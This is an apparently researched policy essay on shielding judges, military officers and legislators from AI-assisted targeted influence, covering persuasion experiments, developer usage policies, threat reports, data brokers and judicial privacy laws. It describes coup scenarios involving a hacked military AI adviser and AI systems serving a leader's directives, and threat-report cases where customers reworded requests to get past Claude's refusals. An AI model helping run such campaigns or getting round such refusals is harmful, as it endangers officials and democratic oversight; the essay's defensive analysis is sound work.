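# Protecting judges, military officers and legislators from targeted AI-driven influence

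## Who the gatekeepers are and how AI-driven influence could reach them

Many uses of public power can go ahead only if particular officials, called gatekeepers, agree to them. A judge has to sign the warrant, an officer has to pass on the order, and enough legislators have to vote for the emergency law.

People have always tried to sway officials, because so much can depend on one person's decision. Targeted influence is an attempt to change what one identified official decides, using material chosen or written for that person. Bribes, blackmail, forged letters and well-briefed lobbyists can all serve this purpose, and states restrict the worst of it with gift bans, limits on who may speak to a judge, security vetting for officers and similar rules. Most of these rules date from a time when people had to do all the work of influence themselves. Large language models, the AI systems behind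 chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of the research, writing and conversation at very little cost.

### Why someone seeking power needs officials

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out the basic argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They point out that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers supply force, civil servants carry out decisions, and a broad workforce produces wealth. Any of them can refuse, which spreads power through society regardless of the constitution.

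Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. So a plotter needs a small number of officers to act and a much larger number to stand aside. One explanation for why mature democracies rarely see coups is that soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That expectation is a weak point, because an officer who would never join a coup may still do nothing if he believes it has already succeeded. Someone who wants him to stand aside can try to change what he believes his colleagues are doing, without changing his values.

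Judges and legislators matter more on the slower route, in which an elected leader removes checks on his power from inside the political system. In one Forethought scenario, a president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first. Officials resign in protest, and the courts, under pressure, let the plan proceed. The president can carry out the plan without the judges' endorsement as long as they don't stop it.

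The scenarios are invented, and the paper's larger worry is that AI could replace soldiers and officials altogether, so that nobody's consent is needed. The paper also says it is unclear how much better than humans AI will be at persuasion and political strategy. The core argument depends on neither point, because as long as people hold these posts, a power-seeker has to win them over, frighten them, fool them or bypass them.

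### What independence means for each office

A gatekeeper's refusal can itself be dangerous, as when an officer defies a lawful order from an elected government. Whether an attempt to influence an official is improper therefore depends on what duties the official has, and to whom.

Judges are supposed to decide cases on the law and the record, meaning the evidence and arguments the parties have put before the court. They should be open to persuasion, but only by material the other side can see and answer. A private message to a judge about a pending case, which lawyers call an ex parte communication, breaks that condition even if it is entirely true.

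Military officers have a narrower kind of independence because they answer to lawful civilian command. They carry out policies they think foolish and refuse plainly illegal orders, but they may not decide which elected government deserves obedience. If an outsider persuades a colonel to ignore a lawful order, the quality of the argument does not excuse the disobedience.

Legislators, by contrast, must stay open to persuasion by the public, including by companies and campaigners with something to gain, because a legislator whom nobody could influence would not represent anyone. Influence corrupts the office when it involves bribes, threats, or hiding who is really speaking.

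The same AI-written letter, tailored to its reader, can be ordinary advocacy when sent to a senator, misconduct when sent privately to a judge, and an attack on civilian control when sent to a general. In all three cases, the outcome to avoid is capture, in which an official or a whole institution reliably serves an outside interest instead of its duty.

### Four channels

AI can influence gatekeepers by arguing with them. For example, a legislator undecided on a bill might spend an evening talking to an interest group's chatbot, which gives her an answer and a figure for each of her doubts.

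Influence can also take the form of inducement, which means offering a benefit or making a threat to change a decision. For example, someone might let a judge know that a well-paid job awaits him after retirement if he rules their way. AI might help them find out about the judge's money troubles and draft the offer, but he would be swayed mainly by the money.

Another form of influence deceives the target about who is speaking. For example, an officer might take a call from software that imitates her commander's voice.

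The last channel is advice from a tool that the official trusts. Many officials and their staff now use AI assistants, which are chatbots or drafting tools built on large language models. Forethought imagines a scenario in which most military personnel consult the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and is already over. The officers consult the adviser themselves, so none of them receives a suspicious message from a stranger.

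Real attempts can combine these kinds of influence, as when a forged voice delivers a threat. They are still worth separating because the defences differ. For example, careful reading helps against a bad argument but not against a bribe, and a genuine lobbyist would pass the identity check that stops an impostor.

### What the persuasion experiments found

Most experiments on AI persuasion concern argument, and most used members of the public. The most thorough test against skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which the UK government's AI Security Institute supported. It reports four preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers fixed and published their plans before collecting data. Across the four, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations, each with a human or an AI system, without being told which.

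The first three experiments covered ten positions on UK policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human opponents included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and world-championship debaters who prepared in advance, practised live and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The third experiment added 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

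AI was more persuasive than all the people it competed with, including debaters and canvassers. Across the first two experiments, it moved attitudes 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. The debaters moved attitudes 6.0 points less than the AI. The canvassers moved them 6.9 points more than the control, but 5.9 points less than the AI systems they competed with.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap in two ways. They gave debaters a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have written at key moments. Separately, they limited the AI to roughly the speed and message length of a human debater.

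| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay (seconds) | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The coached debaters tied with the restricted AI, so the unrestricted AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its output. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and restricted AI about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims they received had almost no relation to their sense that the other party had made things up. However, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, whereas a working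 lobbyist could paste from a file of prepared answers.

If the advantage comes from volume, slowing the exchange and giving someone time to check the claims should reduce it. Courts already do this through written filings with a right of reply, although the experiments did not test their effect.

An official's decision is an act, and changing someone's opinion does not always lead them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, had found sizable effects on political behaviour, but fact-heavy conversations, which shift attitudes most, did less to get people to act. For the fourth experiment, the researchers therefore told the AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to concentrate on the concrete results of a donation. They compared it with 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised over £800,000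 for the charity Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These effects faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect on attitudes was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. This decay matters a great deal in an election campaign that lasts a year. It offers less protection for a ruling or a floor vote, where the persuader can choose the timing and the effect only has to last until the decision.

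Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared leading AI models with each other and with campaign advertising. They tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people, using two disputed American policies, a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. On tuition, talking to a chatbot raised support by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate. In the second round of testing, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The margins of error overlap, but the order was the same on both issues. The team recorded one conversation in that round in which a model declined to argue its assigned side.

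Chatbots' lead over advertising is recent. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by much the same team, found no advantage for chatbots over human campaign videos. The newer comparison used videos of 30 to 60 seconds, which cannot respond to viewers, so some of the lead may come from the conversational format.

The two groups of researchers disagree on why AI persuades. When Chen and colleagues told models to rely on information, Claude and Grok became more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. In their data, conversations full of sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Those that urged a specific action were more persuasive, although this is only a correlation. A defence designed to detect large numbers of factual claims could miss a system that persuades in other ways.

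### From survey participants to officials

The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers from an online panel, talking to a stranger about policies for which they had no responsibility, and they risked nothing by changing their minds. A judge rules on matters in her own field, and she has clerks, opposing lawyers eager to point out a false claim, an appeal court above her and a reputation to lose. Officers and legislators work under similar conditions. These conditions probably weaken the effect, but the experiments cannot show by how much. The experiments also matched strangers with strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's advantage may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts, such as a chief of staff or an old friend from the regiment.

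Some experiments did involve officials or future officials, but they measured other things. In one, described in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators in 2020. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the others, all posing as letters from constituents. Reply rates to the two kinds differed by only 2% overall, though one legislator grew suspicious of a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father. The result is good evidence that legislative offices could not reliably spot machine-written mail even then. But the experiment tracked only replies, so it does not show whether the letters affected any votes.

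Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a target-identification task, followed by advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to over-rely on the algorithm than a comparable sample of the public. This is mildly encouraging about advice from a trusted tool, but cadets are not yet officers, and identifying a target is very different from deciding whether to obey an order.

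Judges have taken part in larger trials. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, covers one trial in which judges followed a risk-scoring tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies in which they often overrode the software. In *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to different combinations of training and access to a purpose-built AI assistant. When Ash and Mehmood registered the trial, they listed outcomes that include job satisfaction, the rate at which judges dispose of cases, and the quality of written rulings, all measures of performance.

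None of these experiments tested whether an AI system could persuade a serving judge, legislator or officer to make a particular decision on a matter before them. Such a test may exist, but the effect sizes reported above do not come from one, so they don't measure how likely an AI system is to sway a court.

### The case that persuasion is not the main danger

Some researchers think the attention to persuasion is misplaced. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, accepts that chatbots change minds in experiments but doubts that they will swing elections soon. Deeply held political views are hard to shift, messages compete for attention, people discount sources they distrust, and they may not bother to talk to a chatbot unless a study pays them. He worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions that use AI carelessly, and about elected leaders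 who break the law and get away with it.

Simon is writing about voters, and some parts of his case apply to officials better than others. His point about attention applies poorly. Judges have to read filings and officers have to read their orders, so they will read a message that gets into those official channels. A court ruling may also depend on a single vote, whereas an election may depend on many thousands. Reaching an official outside those channels may be harder, since staff, identity checks and secure systems restrict access.

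His remark about lawless leaders is the strongest part of the case for this purpose. A leader who can dismiss an officer, withhold a court's funding or end a legislator's career does not need to persuade any of them. There are far more historical examples of such pressure than of officials overcome by persuasion, and none of it requires AI. Safeguards that dealt only with persuasive chatbots would not address these older, better-proven methods.

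### What to ask of a safeguard

Nobody has measured how much AI can influence a gatekeeper, so it makes sense to examine how each safeguard works and where it would fail. The first question is which channels of influence the safeguard covers. A gift ban, for example, addresses inducement but does not help against a cloned voice.

It also matters whether a safeguard depends on the honesty of the person it protects. An official can leave things off a disclosure form, but a rule that two people must approve a step still works if one of them has been bribed and the other has not.

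Protection also depends on who enforces it. An ethics office whose head the president can fire at will may work well against foreign agents and lobbyists but be useless against the president.

Finally, can the safeguard still work against large numbers of easily produced, personalised attempts? Some older defences worked only because mass influence was crude. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received 21.7 million. One campaign generated more than 8 million of them, and a single student with a script produced another 7 million. The manipulation was easy to detect because only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38% of the total. Kreps and Kriner point out in their Brookings article that a language model can write a different text for every comment.

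## Limits on AI systems that write influence campaigns against named officials

Many people who want a language model to write to an official as 500 invented constituents will use one that runs on its developer's servers, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The developer can then refuse the request or close the account before the official receives anything.

### Where a developer can step in

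Developers begin with a usage policy, a published list of what customers may not do. A policy gives the company grounds to act against a customer but does not by itself prevent misuse. OpenAI had banned political campaigning with ChatGPT before the 2024 US election, yet the Washington Post easily got the chatbot to break the rule, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. Researchers at the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary subscription to produce campaign ads personalised for different kinds of voter in about five minutes.

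Developers also train the model itself to refuse such requests. The model can use the whole conversation, including anything the user says about what the text is for. Anthropic tested this with 600 election-related prompts, half harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Those are good scores against people who ask openly, but the model has much less evidence of intent when a user hides the purpose or splits the job into innocent-looking pieces.

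Classifiers are programs, separate from the model, that score requests and answers for signs of misuse. A user who bypasses the model's own safeguards still has to get past them. At the time of the Post's test, OpenAI was developing a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of election or lobbying text, but such a classifier would not flag a request for a single polite letter.

Investigators can review everything an account has done, link it to other accounts and search for its output online. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that a social network usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating, whereas the AI developer may catch it while the user is still choosing targets and drafting. But once the text leaves the developer's platform, the developer can no longer track it directly and has to rely on public sources and other companies.

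If investigators find abuse, Anthropic bans the account, but determined users come back. A man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic found a Kenyan operation only after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender.

### What the policies prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban lobbying outright, along with political campaigning, manipulation, impersonation and profiling people's private information without their permission. They do not give officials special protection. OpenAI explains the campaigning ban in *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which covers mass-produced messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Customers may not generate individually tailored campaign messages even if a person reviews each one first. A letter asking a senator to reject a nominee is not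 about any of those subjects, so it would have to count as lobbying, which OpenAI does not define. Read literally, the lobbying ban could cover a citizen who wants help with one letter.

Anthropic no longer has a general ban on lobbying. Its *Preparing for global elections in 2024* described a policy that prohibited both campaigning and lobbying, and an archived Anthropic policy defined lobbying to include communicating directly with officials to sway them on legislation. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* focuses on deception instead. Customers may not hide who sponsors material meant to influence "public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers", or send public officials automated messages at scale that conceal their artificial origin.

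Anthropic names officials as a group that people might target, but does not mention judges or military officers separately. An openly declared lobbyist could apparently use Claude to draft tailored letters to legislators, while OpenAI's rules would forbid the same work on ChatGPT.

Two policies from Google and Meta use more general wording and do not single out officials. Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 bars deceptive impersonation, misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes, and tracking people without their consent. Meta's 2025 policy for its Llama 4 models bars disinformation, impersonation and passing off the model's output as human.

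Profiling is hard to regulate because many cases fall between ordinary research and abuse. Anthropic forbids compiling dossiers on people in order to "harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm", and also forbids monitoring someone's online activities or associations without consent. A lobbyist would normally prepare a memo on how a senator has voted on farm bills, but not one on her marriage and debts. An analysis of her speeches to find which arguments frighten her falls somewhere in between.

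### What the law adds

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they meet three conditions. The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

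The harm threshold makes the ban hard to apply to gatekeepers. Suppose a legislator changes her vote after reading hundreds of letters from people who do not exist. The letters were deceptive, but a regulator would also have to show that she would have voted differently without them, and that the vote was likely to cause significant harm. A bad law can hurt many people, but usually indirectly and with many other legislators voting for it. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Anthropic's own policy is broader, since it bans products that use manipulative techniques to distort behaviour and does not require proof of serious harm.

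The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign it. Developers of the most capable models who do sign agree to assess and reduce four kinds of large-scale risk, including harmful manipulation, without waiting for a victim to prove harm. The code's description of harmful manipulation covers the targeting of large populations and of high-stakes decision-makers, a group that plainly includes judges, generals and legislators.

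OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The original version of December 2023 treated persuasion as one of the risks to measure before release, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as a downgrading of mass manipulation. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to handle the problem through the terms of service, partly because persuasion risk is difficult to test before release.

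The researcher has a point in the case of officials. A laboratory can measure how persuasive a letter is, but whether the letter is improper often depends on who is paying for it, which becomes known only once the system is in use. His argument is weaker for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot enforce terms of service on a copy running on someone else's computer.

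### What users have tried

AI companies' threat reports are the best record of real attempts, though they cover only what the companies caught and chose to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the clearest refusal. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. The plan included sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents.

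About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report, which indicated that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's investigators searched for the report's hashtags and found matching posts on several sites, which hardly anyone had seen. The YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, and the most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The user said the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. It is unknown whether any politician received a fake complaint.

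In an earlier case, described in OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025), a covert network writing in Chinese used ChatGPT to polish and translate correspondence to a US senator about the nomination of an administration official. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent it. The same network posed as journalists and consultants, and translated offers to pay $2,000 an hour for interviews and to buy classified documents.

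Anthropic's 2026 report adds several operations that involved politicians:

| Target | Work involving Claude | Refusals mentioned | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 members of the European Parliament | Personal files, in an operation Anthropic links to UAE officials | None | Category 3 |
| A Malaysian opposition politician | Dossiers of invented allegations, alongside about 1,000 fake accounts | Partial | Category 2 |
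| Moldova's president | Articles for Russian state media, by a user who also spread false claims about her | None | About 2,000 views for one matched post |
| Kenyan opposition politicians | Posts in batches of 50, written to look spontaneous | None | Category 1 |

The categories come from the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far their content spreads across platforms and into public life. The scale suits propaganda but cannot measure targeted influence, because a private letter that changed a senator's vote might never spread. The European Parliament operation received a 3 for its social media activity, and Anthropic could not establish whether the files on lawmakers reached their intended recipients.

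In the Malaysian case, Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and refused some of the requests. The customer negotiated milder wording and kept building the same capability. If a refusal leaves the account open, the customer can therefore keep revising the wording until the model accepts it.

Most of these operations tried to discredit politicians publicly, and none is shown to have changed an official's decision. Two other cases in Anthropic's report are closer to how someone would try to influence a gatekeeper, although the targets were not officials. People linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, then hold live conversations with his contacts in his name. They also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. In Syria, an operator aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to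 look for people under financial stress or separated from their families and to draft approaches to them. The operator offered some of them payment to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude declined several of the operator's requests, including one for large numbers of fake personas, but the recruitment effort continued.

### One letter and five hundred

Suppose a retired nurse in Ohio asks a chatbot to help her write to her senator opposing a nominee for head of a health agency. She wants to mention the senator's speech about rural hospitals, and the chatbot writes her a good letter.

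Now suppose a consultancy secretly working for a rival of the nominee orders 500 letters. It has studied the senator and knows she worries about seeming to neglect rural voters. Each letter is signed by a different invented constituent and plays on that worry in a different way. One is signed by a retired nurse in Ohio and mentions the speech about rural hospitals. A filter that checks one request at a time cannot distinguish this letter from the real nurse's, because the text may be identical.

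The consultancy's campaign is wrong because it conceals its sponsor, but a careful customer will never mention the sponsor to the model. A model can refuse when a careless customer admits to the deception. The network that wrote to the US senator described its own companies as fronts for collecting intelligence, and the Kenyan customer told Claude to make coordinated posts look like spontaneous public comment.

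False personas are easier to spot in all the letters written from an account than in a single letter. If a user requests letters from a nurse, a farmer and a veteran's widow in one afternoon, that suggests the user is inventing them. But a volunteer at an advice centre may well help three such people write to the same senator, so this pattern justifies a closer look rather than an automatic ban.

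Private data in a request is a stronger sign of an influence campaign, since a constituent doesn't need a senator's medical history. But a consultancy can do its profiling elsewhere and give the chatbot only the conclusion, such as "stress loyalty to small towns", which sounds like normal writing advice.

A limit on message volume per account would stop the consultancy if it used one account, but not if it spread its messages across fifty. The limit would also stop a nurses' union from helping 500 real members write to officials. OpenAI's campaigning rule relies heavily on scale, whereas Anthropic's rule on messages to officials applies only when scale is combined with concealment. Anthropic's rule would not apply to the union if it is open about using AI.

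Threats are the only criterion that a filter can judge from a single letter. Detecting them still requires some knowledge of politics, because a constituent has the right to write "I will vote against you", while "I know where your children go to school" is a crime. Most of the consultancy's letters would contain no threat.

A sensible developer would therefore let its system write the single letter unless the request itself reveals deception, private data or a threat, and leave the search for hidden coordination to investigators who can compare accounts. Refusing everything that might belong to a campaign would keep the nurse from being heard while only inconveniencing the consultancy. The weakness of relying on investigators is that the senator may have voted by the time anyone connects the accounts.

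### A standard for acceptable influence

These criteria concern the sender's conduct, whereas Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, look at how the influence affects people's opinions. Their model of good influence is deliberative polling, in which organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, let them argue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People can accept this as a fair way to change one's mind even when they disagree about the policy.

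The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed 65 policy proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered, and the rest talked about travel. The chatbots generally moved average opinion on the proposals in the same direction as the polls had. This association was statistically significant for both sets of questions, but not in the travel group. Unlike the polls, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

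This is encouraging about ordinary chatbots, which nobody had instructed to push a view. It is little evidence about how a model would behave when working for a hidden client, and the researchers caution that matching results do not prove that the chatbots changed minds by the same means. Their method also relies on averages over many people, so it can be used to test a model but not to assess a single letter to a senator. There is also no deliberative poll on how a judge should rule on a particular motion. The question behind the method still applies to officials: would the person have reached the same view after hearing the other side and having time to check the claims?

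### Objections to limits at the source

Writing to a legislator is a basic political right, and a ban on AI-assisted lobbying most burdens people who cannot afford a lobbyist. Defenders of such bans can answer that the US First Amendment restrains the government rather than a company's terms of service, and that anyone may still write their own letter. That answer gets weaker as a few companies come to supply the tools most people write with, and it fails if a legislature requires those companies to refuse. A rule against deception is easier to defend because people who lobby openly can still use the same tools as everyone else.

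Open-weight models are a more practical problem. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the campaign against Takaichi probably went ahead with locally run Chinese models, which OpenAI's refusal did not affect. The user's status reports described 300 operators in a single province, so the operation could easily do without ChatGPT. A small group with no technical staff would find that harder. Refusing and monitoring also produced evidence, since OpenAI learned of the campaign only because the user asked ChatGPT for help with those reports. But a developer's safeguards cannot protect an official from a well-staffed agency that runs its own model and keeps its reports off the developer's service.

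The normal rules do not fully bind some users. Anthropic may agree different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions case by case. OpenAI still forbids its national security customers to use the tools to evade oversight. These arrangements have legitimate uses, but a government customer could also be the one trying to pressure a judge.

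A developer's own executives and engineers may be even better placed to run an influence campaign against an official if they can use a version of the model without refusal training or switch off the monitoring. The Forethought report on AI-enabled coups treats such exclusive access as a major danger. Possible remedies include logs that the people using the model cannot delete, a second person's approval for removing safeguards, and outside auditors who can inspect the logs and approvals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies contain none of these controls, because the companies wrote those policies to govern their customers.

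## Keeping officials' personal data from people who would profile them

An attacker who runs an open-weight model doesn't have to worry about a developer's refusals, but still needs facts about the official he wants to influence. Privacy laws are meant to make those facts harder to get.

### How a profile comes together

A federal trial judge's rulings and speeches are public, and they show which arguments she has accepted before. A people-search site, which sells reports on named individuals, supplies her home address, phone number and relatives' names. County property records show what she paid for her house, and her financial disclosure report lists her investments. Posts by her friends or children may name a school or a church. Data brokers, companies that sell information about people they don't deal with directly, can add her debts, her health conditions and the movements of her phone.

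People who profile officials can also use stolen data. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that the Chinese military hacked Equifax, a credit reporting agency, in 2017. Privacy laws can't recover a credit file once a foreign intelligence service has a copy.

Private investigators have long been able to build such files, but each one took days or weeks. A language model can do much of the reading and matching cheaply enough to profile every judge on a court. The files on European lawmakers that Anthropic uncovered suggest that someone is already doing this.

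Someone with a file on a judge can use her past rulings to write an argument she will like, and her debts to estimate how large a bribe to offer. A blackmailer can threaten to reveal an illness or affair she has kept secret. Her address and her children's school make a threat of violence credible.

### What a profile adds to an argument

In the largest test so far, personal data added very little to AI's power to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They personalised the conversations by three methods:

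- They put the participant's starting opinion, and the reasons for it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained the model on earlier conversations together with the participants' opinions and nine facts about them, such as age, gender and party.
- They had a second model use the same kinds of information to choose, from several candidate replies, the one most likely to change that person's mind.

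On average, personalisation moved opinions 0.43 percentage points further than the same methods without it (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Personalisation added no more than 1 point with any single method. By comparison, telling a model to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points further than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could, which moved them 8.34 points.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives a much larger figure, citing an experiment by Salvi and colleagues as showing that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. An increase of that size would raise an even chance only to about 64%. Salvi's team gave GPT-4 demographic information about its opponent and compared it with human debaters, as *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) explains. The 81.2% therefore includes the benefit of using GPT-4 instead of a human,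 as well as the benefit of having a profile.

*Sensed but Not Told* also mentions experiments in which messages matched to people's personality or values beat generic ones, and large studies in which they barely did. The quality of the generic message probably explains much of this difference, because a tailored message can improve more on a bland one than on one full of good evidence. A chatbot also learns about the other person from her replies, so a profile may add little to what it would soon find out anyway.

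None of these experiments gave a model anything like a judge's collected rulings. A lawyer who knows how a judge decided similar motions has an advantage that the 0.43-point estimate does not measure. Privacy law cannot remove that advantage, because rulings, votes and speeches have to stay public. It can hide details such as a home address or a child's school, which are very useful for threatening an official but of little use in persuading one. Data protection should therefore do much more against blackmail and intimidation than against persuasion.

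### What the Duke researchers bought

*Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on US Military Personnel* (Sherman, 2023) describes a 12-month Duke University study, funded by the US Military Academy, of what brokers will sell about soldiers and veterans. According to Gizmodo, the team approached 12 brokers and paid between $0.12 and $0.32 per person. At the lower price, records on a thousand officers would cost $120. *Data Brokers Are Selling Service Member Information for Pennies* (2023) reports that the price fell to a cent per person for much larger orders.

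The records named people and included data on their health, finances and religious practices. One file contained contact details and a checklist of health conditions for some 15,000 military personnel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brokers Sell Military Members' Data for Pennies, Study Finds*. Brokers also offered location data, which the team did not buy.

The researchers bought data through two internet domains, one .org and one .asia. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes the brokers' identity checks as inconsistent. "Many brokers just did not seem to notice or care," a member of the team told The Duke Chronicle. One seller refused to supply data from inside a military base but was willing to sell data about people visiting one.

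Sherman told The Record that the study showed the minimum a foreign agency could obtain, since spies can lie about who they are and set up shell companies. The study showed that the data could be bought, but it did not look for cases in which someone had used it to blackmail an officer.

The United States has since restricted foreign sales. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars brokers from supplying sensitive personal data on Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts bulk sales to those four countries, plus Cuba and Venezuela. The rule applies to any quantity of data that a seller markets as being about government or military personnel. Both measures depend on sellers identifying the real buyer, and the Duke team found sellers careless about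 this. Neither stops a domestic buyer, such as a political operative who wants to frighten a judge.

### How a judge gets her address removed

In July 2020 a gunman posing as a delivery driver went to the home of Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey. He killed her son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. The gunman, a lawyer who had appeared before Salas, had found her address in online directories. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law that November, and Congress passed the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act in December 2022. *Judicial Security in the Data Economy* (Ciolli, 2026) explains how the two laws work.

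| | Federal Anderl Act | New Jersey's Daniel's Law |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Current and retired federal judges, close relatives and anyone in their household | Current and former judges, prosecutors, police and child protection investigators, and immediate family living with them |
| Information | Ten categories, including home address, phone number, bank details, vehicle and children's school | Home address and unpublished home phone number |
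| Deadline after a request | 72 hours | 10 business days |
| Who can sue | The federal courts' administrative office or certain chief judges, through the Justice Department | The protected person, or anyone to whom that person has assigned the claim |
| Penalty | A court order, then actual damages for knowingly breaking it (for a government agency, a fine of up to $4,000) | At least $1,000 per violation, plus punitive damages if wilful or reckless |

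Under the federal Act, a judge or her representative writes to each company that displays her information. A data broker then has 72 hours to remove the information and check its other websites, and may not pass it on to others. A government agency that receives a request may keep its records but must mark the information as private. Judges can delegate much of this work to DeleteMe, a commercial service that monitors brokers and sends them removal requests under an arrangement with the federal courts.

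The Act's list of protected information includes almost everything a gunman would need, but it leaves out health conditions and debts. A blackmailer could still legally buy some of the most useful information.

Enforcement is also slow. A company that ignores a judge's request risks only a lawsuit and a court order, and owes damages only if it knowingly disobeys that order. Ciolli found no publicised enforcement action in the Act's first three years. That could mean companies comply, or that nobody pursues those that don't.

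New Jersey made it expensive to ignore a removal request. Atlas Data Privacy, a company that helps officials send these requests, says that more than 19,000 people have assigned it their claims. A company that ignored a valid request from each of them would owe at least $19 million. Atlas has sued people-search sites as well as property, marketing and voter-record firms, alleging that they kept disclosing addresses and phone numbers after the deadline. The courts have not yet decided whether they did.

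Even when a company fully complies with a removal request, the request does not remove data held by other companies or recall copies the company has already sold.

### The fight over Daniel's Law

These laws stop people from publishing true information, so in the United States they must survive First Amendment challenges. In 2024 a federal judge let New Jersey's law stand by reading it to make companies liable only if they were at least negligent. He thought the law would probably be unconstitutional if companies had to pay regardless of fault. The companies appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, which asked the state's supreme court what the law required.

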